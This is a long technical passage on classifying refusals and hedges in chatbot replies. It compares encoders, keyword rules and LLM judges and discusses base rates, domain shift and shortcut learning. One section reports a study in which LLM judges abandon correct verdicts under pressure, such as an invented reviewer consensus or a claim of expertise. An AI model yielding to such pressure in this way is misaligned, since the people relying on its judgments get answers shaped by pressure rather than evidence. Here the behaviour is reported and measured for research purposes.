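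When a language model writes the text as well as the label, the text may not resemble real replies, which adds a second source of error. Von Recum and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on synthetic refusals and tested it on the refusals labelled by four human annotators. It chose the majority's category 37% of the time, compared with about 8% by chance. Part of the shortfall came from the encoder, since a simple classifier that was also trained on synthetic data but used a much larger model's embeddings reached 52%, about the same as the best LLM judge they tried. Low agreement among the annotators also limits the score any classifier could reach.

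Lu and Smith tested two ways of choosing which machine-labelled texts people should relabel. The first chose the texts whose labels the 7B model was least certain about, and raised F1 on the manifestos only from 60.6 to 62.5. The second had the model label each text several times with different examples in the prompt, and sent the text to people whenever the answers changed. This raised F1 to 78.0, close to the 79.4 from human labels alone. The second method needs several model calls per text as well as the human work, and it can't catch an error that the model repeats every time.

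## How trained classifiers compare with rules and LLM judges on familiar text

In published tests on text that resembles their training data, fine-tuned encoders label refusals with about 88% to 99% accuracy. They beat simpler trained models by six to eight percentage points in the two studies that compared them. Their advantage is smaller for hedges, and in a study of spoken tutoring, a method that needs less computation did better. These scores come from test examples collected the same way as the training examples, and accuracy is usually lower on other kinds of text.

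### Refusals

In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) hand-labelled 1,706 replies that ChatGPT gave to political, offensive and harmless prompts in the months after its release. They had planned to use two labels, but many replies neither plainly complied nor plainly refused, and they ended up with eight categories. For training, they merged six of these into two classes and left out the other two. Their "refusal" class included 215 replies that answered a more acceptable question, 61 that disputed the prompt's premise and 21 that disowned an answer before giving it.

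BERT labelled 96.5% of the replies correctly, compared with 90.6% for logistic regression and 86.7% for a random forest. Logistic regression adds up a learned weight for each word or phrase, while a random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. Both used counts of phrases up to three words long, with extra weight for phrases that occur in few replies. Both also learned from the same labels as BERT, unlike a handwritten keyword list, which would probably have done worse.

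The data made this task fairly easy. ChatGPT's refusals shared stock phrases, and "cannot", "sorry" and "AI language model" were among the strongest predictors of a refusal in the logistic regression. In addition, 700 of the prompts came from a few templates, such as a request for a poem praising a named politician. Replies to such prompts can be nearly identical, and if the researchers split them at random between training and testing, all three scores are too high. The result is now mainly of historical interest because newer models word their refusals differently.

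In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) set a harder task, sorting replies into five categories. The replies came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, trained RoBERTa-large on most of them, and ran the classifier on nearly 100,000 replies.

| Category | What the model does | Share of hand-labelled replies | Share of all replies, according to the classifier |
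|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Answers with no refusal or disclaimer | 40.6% | 87.2% |
| Ethical refusal | Declines for legal, moral or safety reasons | 17.0% | 2.7% |
| Technical refusal | Declines for lack of information or ability | 17.8% | 3.2% |
| Ethical disclaimer | Raises an ethical concern, then attempts the task | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| Technical disclaimer | Mentions a limitation, then attempts the task | 21.7% | 5.7% |

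RoBERTa-large chose the right category for 88% of the test replies and BERT for 87%. The best model based on word counts, a random forest, reached 80%, and logistic regression reached 72%. The test set had about 700 replies, too few for the one-point gap to be strong evidence that RoBERTa is better than BERT. A program that always answered "normal" would get about 41%, a higher baseline than the 20% from random guessing that Pasch uses. Only about 20 of the test replies were ethical disclaimers, so a classifier could miss all of them and lose three points of accuracy.

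The way Pasch chose the replies also affects the score. To avoid reading thousands of ordinary answers, Pasch labelled only pairs in which at least one reply contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "as an AI model". Pasch labelled both replies in each pair, so the data include some refusals without a listed phrase, but only when the other model's reply had one. The 88% is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier finds indirect refusals, which are the ones keyword rules miss.

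### An encoder against a keyword rule

Unlike those two studies, *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested an actual keyword rule. The researchers asked four Chinese models to say good, bad or harmful things about 240 social groups, often while playing a character, and collected more than 1.4 million replies. Their rule searched for Chinese phrases such as "I refuse to fulfil this request". They trained their encoder, a Chinese version of BERT, on labelled replies from one of the four models, Qwen.

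On a validation set of Qwen's replies, the rule flagged 24.5% as refusals and BERT flagged 29.5%. Human annotators checked a sample of 100 replies that BERT had flagged and the rule had not, and confirmed that 98 were refusals.

These figures imply that the rule's recall was at most about 83%. BERT alone must have flagged at least 5% of the replies, and if 98% of those were refusals, the rule missed refusals amounting to at least 4.9% of all replies. Even if every reply the rule flagged was a refusal, its recall was at most 24.5 / (24.5 + 4.9). The check can't establish BERT's recall, because it left out replies that neither method flagged and replies that only the rule flagged.

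Some of BERT's extra refusals may come from the broader definition used to label its training data. The paper defines a refusal as a reply that explicitly declines, but its annotators labelled a training reply a refusal if it contained no evaluation of the social group. For example, if a prompt asked for something bad about people from Shanghai and the model gave neutral facts about the city, the annotators would label the reply a refusal, even though the model hadn't declined and no phrase list would catch it.

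Liu, Feng and colleagues had three annotators label 1,200 of Qwen's replies for training and testing. BERT was right on 91.7% of the test replies, compared with about 58% for a program that never flagged a refusal. Ten rounds of cross-validation, each with different test replies, gave accuracies from 88.3% to 95.8%, so a single score from a small test set can easily be off by several points.

The researchers then used the same classifier for all four models to apply a single criterion for refusal, though they caution that it may be less sensitive to the other models' wording. On the first attempt at a prompt, it found refusal rates of about 7% for DeepSeek, 20% for Ernie, 30% for Qwen and nearly 50% for Hunyuan. The gap between DeepSeek and Hunyuan is probably too wide to be a labelling error, but the gap between Ernie and Qwen is less certain because the 91.7% figure applies only to Qwen.

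In the main analysis, a prompt counted as refused only if the classifier flagged all three of the model's replies to it, so one missed refusal was enough to exclude a prompt. If the classifier had 90% recall and its errors were independent, it would flag all three replies for only 73% (0.9³) of the prompts that a model always refuses. Errors on similar replies tend to occur together, so the actual loss is probably smaller.

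### Reading a high accuracy score

Accuracy figures from different studies are hard to compare because the mix of classes differs, so the table also includes the score of a program that always gives the most common label.

| Source | Labels | Always the most common label | Best word-count model | Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuter and Schulze | 2 | 62% | 90.6% | BERT, 96.5% |
| Pasch | 5 | 41% | 80% | RoBERTa-large, 88% |
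| Liu, Feng and colleagues | 2 | 58% | Not tested | Chinese BERT, 91.7% |
| ProtectAI | 2 | About 88% | Not tested | DistilRoBERTa, 98.9% |

ProtectAI's classifier has the highest accuracy and also the easiest baseline. On ProtectAI's own evaluation set, it had a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 98.1%. Together with the accuracy, these figures imply that about 12% of the texts were refusals. A classifier with this precision and recall would overstate the refusal rate by about 6% (0.981 / 0.928 = 1.057). For example, it would report 12.7% instead of 12%.

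Test sets with equal numbers of refusals and non-refusals can overstate a classifier's precision on text where refusals are rarer. On natong19's balanced test set of 5,800 replies, Nous Research's classifier Minos correctly flagged 2,782 of the 2,900 refusals and wrongly flagged 103 of the 2,900 other replies, a precision of 96.4%. In Chatbot Arena, Pasch's classifier labelled only about 6% of replies as refusals. If 6% of replies were refusals and Minos kept the same error rates, it would flag about 9.1% of replies (0.959 × 6% + 0.0355 × 94%), and only 63% of the flagged replies would be refusals.

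### Hedges in conversation

For hedging, the most detailed comparison on familiar text uses speech and predates current chatbots. In *You might think about slightly revising the title*, Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2023) studied 24 American teenagers who tutored each other in algebra. About 8.5% of the 23,156 clauses in the data were hedged. The hedges fell into three classes, which were words that weaken or blur a statement ("It's actually eight"), markers of personal opinion ("I think", "I would") and softening apologies ("Oh sorry, six b").

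The researchers wrote a set of regular expressions, fine-tuned BERT, and trained boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The boosted trees used the label from the regular expressions as an input, along with counts of words and word pairs.

| Method | Average F1 on the three hedge classes | Average F1 with "not hedged" included |
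|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 67.6 | 94.7 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 70.6 | 94.9 |
| Boosted trees with the rule's label | 68.8 | 95.0 |
| The same, plus words and word pairs | 78.2 | 96.5 |
| The same, plus parts of speech and word categories | 79.0 | 96.7 |

BERT beat the rules by only three points, little more than the standard deviation across its own runs (2.3). The trees beat BERT by more than eight points. Most of their gain came from words and word pairs, and adding gaze, smiles and tutoring moves made no significant difference. These gaps are harder to see in the last column, where nearly every method scores very well because the average includes the common "not hedged" class.

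Raphalen and colleagues conclude that hedging depends mainly on particular words. Their data supports this for short spoken clauses, but it may also favour word-based methods. They based their rules partly on the manual the annotators had used. When they corrected the labels, they rechecked the clauses marked as hedges and only those unhedged clauses that contained "just" or "would". A hedge in unusual words that the first annotators had missed would therefore have stayed in the "not hedged" class. The trees also received the rule's label and BERT did not, which could explain part of the trees' lead.

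The trees made better use of ambiguous words such as "would" than the rules did. Adding "would" made the rules perform worse, because the word often has nothing to do with hedging. But it was one of the most useful inputs to the trees, which could combine it with nearby words and the length of the clause.

The researchers also trained boosted trees on sentence embeddings, the vectors a pre-trained encoder produces, without fine-tuning the encoder. The F1 on hedges was only 35.0. These embeddings mostly reflect a sentence's topic, so "I think you should add 5" and "You should add 5" have similar vectors. Fine-tuning can move those vectors apart.

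### Certainty in scientific findings

Hedge words are a weaker guide when the label is how certain a whole sentence sounds. In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) had annotators rate the certainty of findings from news articles and research abstracts on a six-point scale. They trained models to predict the average rating and measured how well the predictions correlated with people's ratings on test sentences.

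| Model | Correlation, full test set | Correlation, random sample only |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted hedge words | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Weights for all words | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa-base, mean of five runs | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT, mean of five runs | 0.63 | 0.57 |

SciBERT is an encoder pre-trained on scientific papers. Pei and Jurgens used the model from its best run, which scored 0.70, for the rest of their study, but 0.63 is the better estimate of what another team would get. SciBERT's lead over RoBERTa-base, a general-purpose encoder, was not statistically significant, so RoBERTa-base was nearly as good even on scientific text.

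Hedge words failed partly because most findings in a natural sample contain none. The sentence "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" expresses strong doubt without a word from the hedge list. The result of −0.02 may understate how useful hedge words are in general. In the annotated data, the number of hedges correlated moderately with certainty (0.55 in absolute value). A model that gives each of many rare words its own weight can easily learn bad weights from a small training set, and a plain count might have done better on the test sentences.

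### When context helps

Most of the improvement in the certainty study came from using all the words instead of a fixed list. The model that gives every word a weight but ignores word order reached 0.55, against 0.63 for SciBERT. SciBERT's advantage was wider on the random sample (0.57 against 0.44), which is closer to the text a researcher would want to measure.

Context helps a classifier more when the same phrase appears in several classes. In Pasch's data, "As an AI language model" may open a refusal or a disclaimer, depending on whether the rest of the reply attempts the task. Word counts contain some clues to this, but an encoder can relate the opening to what follows. Context helps less in the tutoring data, where most of the evidence in a clause such as "I guess it's nine" is in the words "I guess", which a count of word pairs already includes.

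Using context helps a classifier little if the text doesn't contain the answer. Reuter and Schulze also tried to predict from the prompt alone whether ChatGPT would refuse. On this task, BERT's lead over logistic regression shrank from 5.9 points to 2.0 (75.9% against 73.9%). Whether ChatGPT refused could depend on a single name in the prompt, OpenAI's policies and random variation in ChatGPT's replies.

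A developer can find out how much context matters for a new task by comparing the encoder with logistic regression on word and phrase counts, which trains in seconds on a few thousand sentences. If logistic regression scores within a point or two of the encoder on the same test set, it may be preferable because anyone can inspect its weights.

### Are LLM judges more accurate?

Pasch's study allows a rough comparison between an encoder and a prompted model. GPT-4-turbo, an OpenAI model, labelled all 3,500 replies using written instructions and no examples. Its agreement with the human labels had a kappa of 0.67. To compare this with RoBERTa's 88%, one can work out the agreement expected by chance from the shares of the five categories:

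0.406² + 0.170² + 0.029² + 0.178² + 0.217² ≈ 0.27

If GPT-4-turbo used the categories about as often as the human annotator, chance agreement would be about 27%, and a kappa of 0.67 would mean raw agreement of about 76% (0.27 + 0.67 × 0.73). By the same method, RoBERTa's 88% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. RoBERTa did better, although it was tested on 700 replies and GPT-4-turbo on all 3,500.

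Pasch then reviewed 50 disagreements between GPT-4-turbo and the human labels, and sided with the human label in 49. Some of the model's mistakes were basic, such as labelling "Yes, I can bench press 100 pounds" as a refusal. It also took a closing offer of further help as evidence that a refusal was only a disclaimer. But Pasch appears to have done both the original labelling and the review, which probably favours the human labels. RoBERTa also had an advantage because it was trained on about 2,450 of the same annotator's labels, from which it could learn habits that written instructions would not contain.

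GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, and a current judge would probably do better. On a simpler yes-or-no task, the newer GPT-4o agreed with people on 94% of the 200 replies that Quan and colleagues checked. Pecher and colleagues found that encoders needed a few hundred labels to outperform prompted language models on comparable yes-or-no tasks, but the language models they tested were also from 2024 or earlier. None of these comparisons tested an encoder against a 2026 judge on the same labels, so it is unclear which would now be more accurate.

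### Cost and speed

An encoder costs less per item than an LLM judge, but judge prices vary so much that cost may not decide the choice between them. In the cybersecurity study described earlier, labelling 11,451 tweets cost less than $0.70. At that rate, labelling the 1.476 million replies in the Chinese study would cost about $90. But those replies could be up to 500 tokens long, and stronger models cost more per token, so the actual cost could be ten or a hundred times higher.

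Most of the work in training an encoder is labelling examples by hand. If each label takes 19 seconds, as in the labelling project described earlier, three annotators who each label all 1,200 replies that Liu, Feng and colleagues used would need about 19 hours in total. An LLM judge needs no training labels, but the team still has to label a few hundred examples to measure its accuracy.

Encoders are also faster, because they process the whole input once and output a score. A judge generates its answer token by token, and a reasoning model may generate hundreds of tokens before answering. Speed also depends heavily on input length. natong19 tested classifiers with 512-token inputs in batches of 16 on one graphics card, and a 20-token sentence would take much less computation. RoBERTa-large is small enough to run on ordinary hardware. The weights file in Human-CentricAI's *LLM-Refusal-Classifier*,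 the public release of Pasch's classifier, is 1.42 gigabytes.

### Repeatability

A downloaded encoder gives the same text the same label every time, except that rounding differences between machines could change the label when a score is almost exactly at the threshold. Other researchers can run the same weights years later, but they need to record which version they used because developers sometimes replace files. In Human-CentricAI's repository, the current weights were uploaded about seven months after the vocabulary files, so people who downloaded the classifier earlier may have had different weights. Retraining an encoder on the same data is less repeatable than rerunning the old weights.

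*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, measured how often LLM judges change their labels. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on fourteen labelling tasks, including hedging and refusal in replies to political prompts. The researchers recorded each judge's verdict, then tried changes that should not affect it: repeating the request, adding a random string of characters to the instructions, and swapping the order of two opposing arguments. On average, the judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts.

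The researchers then argued with the judges for up to ten turns. The table shows the average share of verdicts that changed. On the five-point scale, only a change of two or more points counted, which partly explains why the figures for that scale are often lower.

| Type of pressure | Hedging, yes or no | Hedging, 1 to 5 | Refusal, yes or no | Refusal, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 11.9% | 12.9% | 26.9% | 27.3% |
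| A counterargument | 30.1% | 11.3% | 36.0% | 22.6% |
| A claim of expert authority | 39.1% | 16.1% | 40.7% | 29.4% |
| An invented consensus of reviewers | 54.0% | 31.6% | 69.2% | 50.2% |
| New arguments from another language model | 64.0% | 71.9% | 67.7% | 64.8% |

Individual judges differed widely from these averages. On the yes-or-no hedging task, GPT-5.2 kept its verdict 88.5% of the time across all types of pressure, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet did so 12.5% of the time. The ranking also depended on the task and scale, so a judge that is stable at labelling toxicity might not be stable at labelling hedges.

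These rates overstate the instability of an ordinary labelling run. The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, and used only 50 pairs of prompts each for hedging and refusal. In an ordinary run, the judge is also asked for each label once and its answer isn't challenged, so the 2% to 9% range is more relevant. At that rate, 20 to 90 labels would change in a set of 1,000 similarly difficult sentences. If equal numbers changed in each direction, the reported rate would stay the same, but a comparison of individual replies would change.

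The pressure tests matter to teams that ask a judge "Are you sure?" to catch mistakes. On the datasets with known correct answers, judges under pressure changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse. The study couldn't check this for hedging and refusal because the political prompts had no agreed answers. *Jagged Judges* suggests that a safer way to find doubtful labels is to have several models label each item once and look for disagreement. Among the low-cost predictors, disagreement best predicted which verdicts would later change. People can then review the items on which the models disagree.

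### Choosing a method

An LLM judge is the better choice for a small or one-off study, or while the team is still revising its definition of a label. The team can edit a judge's instructions in minutes, without relabelling training data as it would for an encoder. A judge also suits labels that depend on a long conversation, and categories too rare to supply a few hundred positive examples.

An encoder makes more sense once the definition is settled and the team has many similar texts to label, especially if the team will repeat the measurement for years. It is also the practical option when confidential text cannot leave the team's computers, unless the team can run a capable judge on them. For short, formulaic sentences, boosted trees or logistic regression may do as well as an encoder with less effort. Rules alone are enough when the wording hardly varies, and they can provide useful inputs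 to a trained model when it varies more.

If two methods both seem suitable, the team can run them on the same human-labelled test set and look at the items where only one was right. McNemar's test, which Liu, Feng and colleagues used to compare BERT with their rule, assesses whether such a difference could be chance:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

b is the number of items that only the first method labelled correctly, and c is the number that only the second did. Suppose 500 sentences include 30 that are labelled correctly only by the encoder and 12 only by the judge. The encoder is 3.6 percentage points more accurate, and χ² is 18² / 42, or about 7.7. If the methods were equally accurate, values above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time, so the encoder's lead is probably real for that kind of text.

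## Why accuracy falls on text from a new domain

A fine-tuned encoder learns which wording goes with which label in its training data. Suppose a team trains a refusal classifier on chatbot replies from 2024, then uses it to study a 2026 model that answers medical questions. The new replies may use different phrases and contain fewer refusals, and the new study may define refusal differently. Each change causes a different kind of error, and basic probability gives a way to tell them apart.

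### The three shifts

Let x be a text and y its label, with 1 for a refusal (or a hedge) and 0 for anything else. The joint distribution P(x, y) is the probability of drawing a particular text with a particular label. It factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

P(x) is how common the text is, and P(y | x) is the probability that this text has label y. P(y) gives the base rate, and P(x | y) describes how texts with that label are worded. With S for the source domain and T for the target domain, each shift is a change in one of these factors:

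- Covariate shift: P_S(x) ≠ P_T(x), while P(y | x) stays the same. A hedge classifier trained on biology papers has to label news reports full of "allegedly", which it has rarely seen.
- Prior shift: P_S(y) ≠ P_T(y), while P(x | y) stays the same. Models refuse in the same words as before, but in 1% of replies instead of 12%.
- Concept shift: P_S(y | x) ≠ P_T(y | x) because the labelling rule has changed. One study counts "Please consult a professional" as a refusal and another counts it as ordinary advice.

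Real domain changes usually involve all three. Szarvas and colleagues assumed that both P(x) and P(y | x) differed between their text collections. They also warn that researchers use the names for these problems inconsistently, so it is safer to check which factor a paper means than to rely on the name it uses.

### New wording and new word senses

Covariate shift lowers accuracy because classifiers make more errors on wording that was rare in training, and such wording can be more common in the new domain. The correct label for each text doesn't change, so a perfect classifier would be unaffected. Suppose a classifier mislabels 2% of sentences with familiar wording and 30% of sentences with unfamiliar wording. If 5% of source sentences have unfamiliar wording, its error rate on the source domain is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%. If half the target sentences have unfamiliar wording, its error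 rate on the target domain is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%.

The words used to express uncertainty vary a lot between fields. In the texts that Szarvas and colleagues annotated, "putative" and "hypothesis" were among the most frequent signs of uncertain belief in biomedical writing but rare in news and Wikipedia articles. Words such as "allege" and "rumor" showed the opposite pattern. The biomedical texts also contained 89% of the cues that mark something as under investigation, such as "examine".

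Even punctuation can differ between domains. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, a 2026 paper on moral dilemmas, found curly apostrophes, which would have broken its search patterns, in 134 replies from OpenAI's o3 and none from GPT-4o. An encoder may split "can’t" into different tokens from "can't", and a training set from GPT-4o alone might contain only the straight form.

A new sense of a familiar word is harder to notice. "Evaluate" can mean "judge", as in a study designed "to evaluate" a protein's role in forming blood cells. Szarvas and colleagues count this use as a sign of uncertainty because the role is still in question. It can also mean "calculate", as in "Our method was evaluated on the Lindahl benchmark", which expresses no uncertainty. The two senses differ in frequency between cell biology and bioinformatics, and the bioinformatics papers used "evaluate" in a special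 mathematical sense that never occurred in the biomedical abstracts.

This is concept shift if the classifier's input is only the word, because the probability that "evaluate" signals uncertainty, P(y | x), has changed. If the input is the whole sentence, it is covariate shift, because each sentence keeps its correct label and only the mix of sentences has changed. But an encoder trained on the abstracts had no examples of the mathematical sense, so it may have learned to treat "evaluate" as a cue in any context. It would then wrongly flag bioinformatics sentences as uncertain.

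A word's usual meaning can change with genre even when the subject stays the same. In abstracts on human blood cells, "indicate" mostly meant "suggest", while in full papers on the same subject it meant "signal".

### How a lower base rate reduces precision

ProtectAI reports an accuracy of 98.87%, a recall of 98.10% and a precision of 92.79% for its refusal classifier. These three figures are enough to work out the base rate in its evaluation set, called π here, and the false-alarm rate:

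1. The classifier misses 1.90% of refusals, so misses make up 0.0190π of all texts.
2. It correctly flags 0.9810π of all texts. Since these are 92.79% of its flags, false alarms make up 0.9810π × (1 / 0.9279 − 1) = 0.0762π.
3. Misses and false alarms together are the 1.13% of texts it gets wrong, so 0.0952π = 0.0113 and π is about 11.9%.
4. False alarms are therefore 0.0762 × 11.9%, or about 0.90% of all texts. Non-refusals are 88.1% of the texts, so the false-alarm rate is 0.90 / 88.1, or about 1.03%.

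Under pure prior shift, recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same because the wording within each class does. If only 1% of texts are refusals, precision becomes:

precision = (0.9810 × 0.01) / (0.9810 × 0.01 + 0.0103 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49

In 10,000 such texts, the classifier would catch 98 of the 100 refusals and wrongly flag about 102 of the 9,900 other texts. Just over half of its flags would be wrong, and the measured refusal rate would be twice the true rate.

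| True refusal rate | Precision | Reported refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 49.6% |
| 12% | 93% | 12.7% |
| 5% | 83% | 5.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 2.0% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1.1% |

A rate near 1% is realistic for everyday requests, judging by the *CompOrca* estimate.

When refusals are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, which is hard to measure accurately when it is this small. ProtectAI's training log lists slightly better figures for the last epoch than the headline results: 99.39% accuracy, 99.05% recall and 95.96% precision. These figures imply the same base rate but a false-alarm rate of only 0.56%, which would raise precision at a 1% refusal rate from 49% to 64%. The two sets of results differ in accuracy by only half a percentage point on the evaluation set.

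Prior shift also changes what the classifier's output means. Where refusals are rarer, an ambiguous sentence such as "I can't do that" is less likely to be one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a text is a refusal change by a constant factor:

target odds = source odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

When the base rate of refusals falls from 12% to 1%, the odds that a given sentence is a refusal are multiplied by about 0.074. A sentence with a 90% chance of being a refusal in the source domain has odds of 9 to 1. In the target domain, its odds are about 0.67 to 1, or a 40% chance. The classifier would still output 0.90 and label the sentence a refusal, although it probably isn't one.

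### The same text under another definition

Under concept shift, a classifier that reproduces its training labels perfectly can still mislabel text in a new study. Under the judge instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), a reply is a refusal only if it provides no substantive answer, so a reply that answers part of the request, or answers with warnings and moralising, does not count. Other studies label such replies partial refusals, and a classifier trained on those labels would overcount refusals under the stricter definition.

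*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* includes advice to consult a professional, therapist or ethicist among its refusal patterns. This makes sense for that study because models had to give verdicts on invented dilemmas. One dilemma asked whether to push a person off a footbridge when that is the only way to save several lives. In 28 replies, OpenAI's o1-mini treated it as a real crisis and referred the user to mental health services instead of giving a verdict. In a study of medical advice, however, "consult a professional" often follows a complete answer, so labels based on the same pattern would count many helpful replies as refusals.

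Zhang and colleagues count "I'm not sure about that" as a refusal because they were training a model to withhold information about certain subjects. In a study of how models express confidence, the same sentence would count as genuine uncertainty.

More source data can't correct this kind of error, because the classifier would only learn the old definition more precisely. Unlabelled text can't be used to detect it either, because the wording of the replies may not have changed.

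### Shortcuts in fine-tuned encoders

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but doesn't define it. Fine-tuning favours shortcuts because the slope of the loss, p − y, is small for examples that the classifier already gets right. Suppose nearly all training refusals contain "sorry" and almost no other replies do. Once the classifier assigns a p of 0.97 to replies with "sorry", the slope for those refusals is only −0.03, so they cause little further change. The few refusals without an apology still have large slopes, but there are too few for the classifier to learn much about indirect refusals.

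Reply length can also mislead a classifier. If refusals in the training data are two sentences long and answers average twenty, length separates the two classes well. A classifier that relies on length could then flag a new model's short answer, such as "Yes, until Friday", as a refusal.

A third possible shortcut is the style of whichever model wrote the text. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT to identify which of five chat models had written a reply. BERT was right 91.1% of the time, against 20% by chance, and a stronger text encoder reached 97.1%. Shuffling the words in each reply barely reduced accuracy, which means much of the signal is in word choice.

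If one model wrote most of the refusals in a training set and other models wrote most of the answers, a classifier could do well by recognising which model wrote the text. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the model behind a reply. When they trained on replies to one collection of prompts and tested on replies to another, accuracy was still between 88% and 99%. A refusal classifier that relied on a model's style could therefore keep working on new topics, which would make the shortcut hard to detect, and then fail on a new model.

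ProtectAI's classifier could have learned a similar shortcut from its training data. The refusals in that data came from various language models, while the normal replies came from datasets built for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chatbots on people's preferences. Part of the classifier's accuracy may come from differences between these sources. ProtectAI reports no test that would rule this out.

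### Experiments that remove the shortcut

A correlation in the training data doesn't prove that a classifier uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested this directly on BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. Their main task was natural language inference, in which the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They worked in four steps:

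1. A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false.
2. The researchers kept the patterns that went with one label in two separate parts of the data.
3. A language model edited examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a second model checked the edits.
4. The researchers compared the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit.

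BERT and RoBERTa both relied on word overlap between the two sentences. When the researchers reduced this overlap, the probability of "follows" fell by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Removing negation from the second sentence lowered the probability of "contradicts" by about 8 points. When the second sentence was much longer than the first, removing the difference in length lowered the probability of "neither" by 11 points. BERT used nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa used six.

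In a check of 100 edits, six had changed the correct label, so even a perfect classifier should change its answer for those. Such edits could account for up to about 6 points of an average fall in accuracy, which makes the negation result less certain than the word-overlap result.

The pattern most strongly associated with a label, a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, failed the test on both encoders. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. That is right in general, but this example is weak support. The pattern's average effect, 7.4 points, was close to that of negation, and the pattern was rare, so the test may have had too few examples.

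The effects were larger for toxic comments. Removing religious words lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 43 points on both encoders, and removing frequent uses of "you" lowered it by about 40. These figures are upper limits on each pattern's effect, because the edits often removed several patterns at once.

On film reviews, the method found no shortcuts in a single BERT model. It tested words such as "excellent" and "awful", which Ravuru and Srivastava regard as part of what the task measures. Refusals contain both wording of this kind and possible shortcuts. "I can't help with that" states the refusal, but a model can drop the polite "sorry" without becoming more willing to help.

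The method can test only patterns that fit in a line of code, so it would miss shortcuts based on topic or style. Neither encoder tested was a refusal or hedge classifier. In related work, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) report in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that classifiers for harmful content can rely too heavily on refusal wording.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier trained in one domain can do in another:

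ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- h is the classifier, and ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of source and target texts that it mislabels.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two sets of texts, ignoring their labels. Take any two classifiers of the same type as h and measure how often they disagree in each domain. The divergence is twice the largest possible difference between those two rates.
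- λ (lambda) is the lowest total error, source plus target, that any single classifier of this type could achieve.

The target error is at most the source error, plus a penalty for how much the texts differ, plus λ, the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the class can achieve on both domains. To prove this, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. In the target domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
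2. Their rate of disagreement in the target is at most their rate in the source plus ½ d(S, T), by the definition of divergence.
3. They disagree in the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) = λ.

The bound is useful mainly as a list of what can go wrong. A low source error guarantees little if either of the other terms is large. The divergence can be examined without any labels by training a second classifier to tell source texts from target texts. If it misclassifies a share e_S of the source texts and e_T of the target texts, a simpler version of the divergence is about 2(1 − e_S − e_T). This is 0 when the classifier only guesses and 2 when it is always right.

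Results from Sun and colleagues show how loose the bound may be. For pairs of chat models, their strongest encoder identified which model wrote a text at least 97.2% of the time. An error of 2.8% on each side gives an estimated divergence of about 1.89, half of which is 0.94, so the bound would allow a target error of more than 94%. Yet a refusal classifier could transfer almost perfectly between two such models if both refuse in similar words, because the differences that identify the author needn't affect the label. The bound has to cover the worst case, so it treats these differences the same as ones that do affect the label.

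Sampling error weakens the guarantee further. Ben-David and colleagues add a term for estimating divergence from a limited number of texts, and it grows with the flexibility of the classifier. For a simple linear classifier on vectors of 768 numbers, with 10,000 unlabelled texts from each domain and 95% confidence, the term is about 4.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound places no limit on the error. Reducing the term to 1 would take about 330,000 texts from each domain, and the term would be larger for a full encoder, which is far more flexible. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) adds that the divergence may be hard to estimate in practice, because it requires a search for the largest difference over all the classifiers.

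Estimating λ requires target labels, which a team trying to avoid more annotation doesn't have. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that even zero divergence may not be enough for good transfer. For example, if two studies use identical texts but label 10% of them differently, any classifier is wrong on each of those texts by at least one study's labels, so λ is at least 10%.

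The bound also covers only the overall error rate. If 1% of replies in the new domain are refusals, a classifier can miss all of them and still have an error rate of 1% there.

### Why confidence can stay high

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't ensure that the classifier gives probabilities near 0.5 for text unlike its training data, though that would help. The output depends on a score, z = w · h + b, where h is now the vector for the text. The score measures how far that vector lies to one side of a boundary between the classes, not how close it is to any training example.

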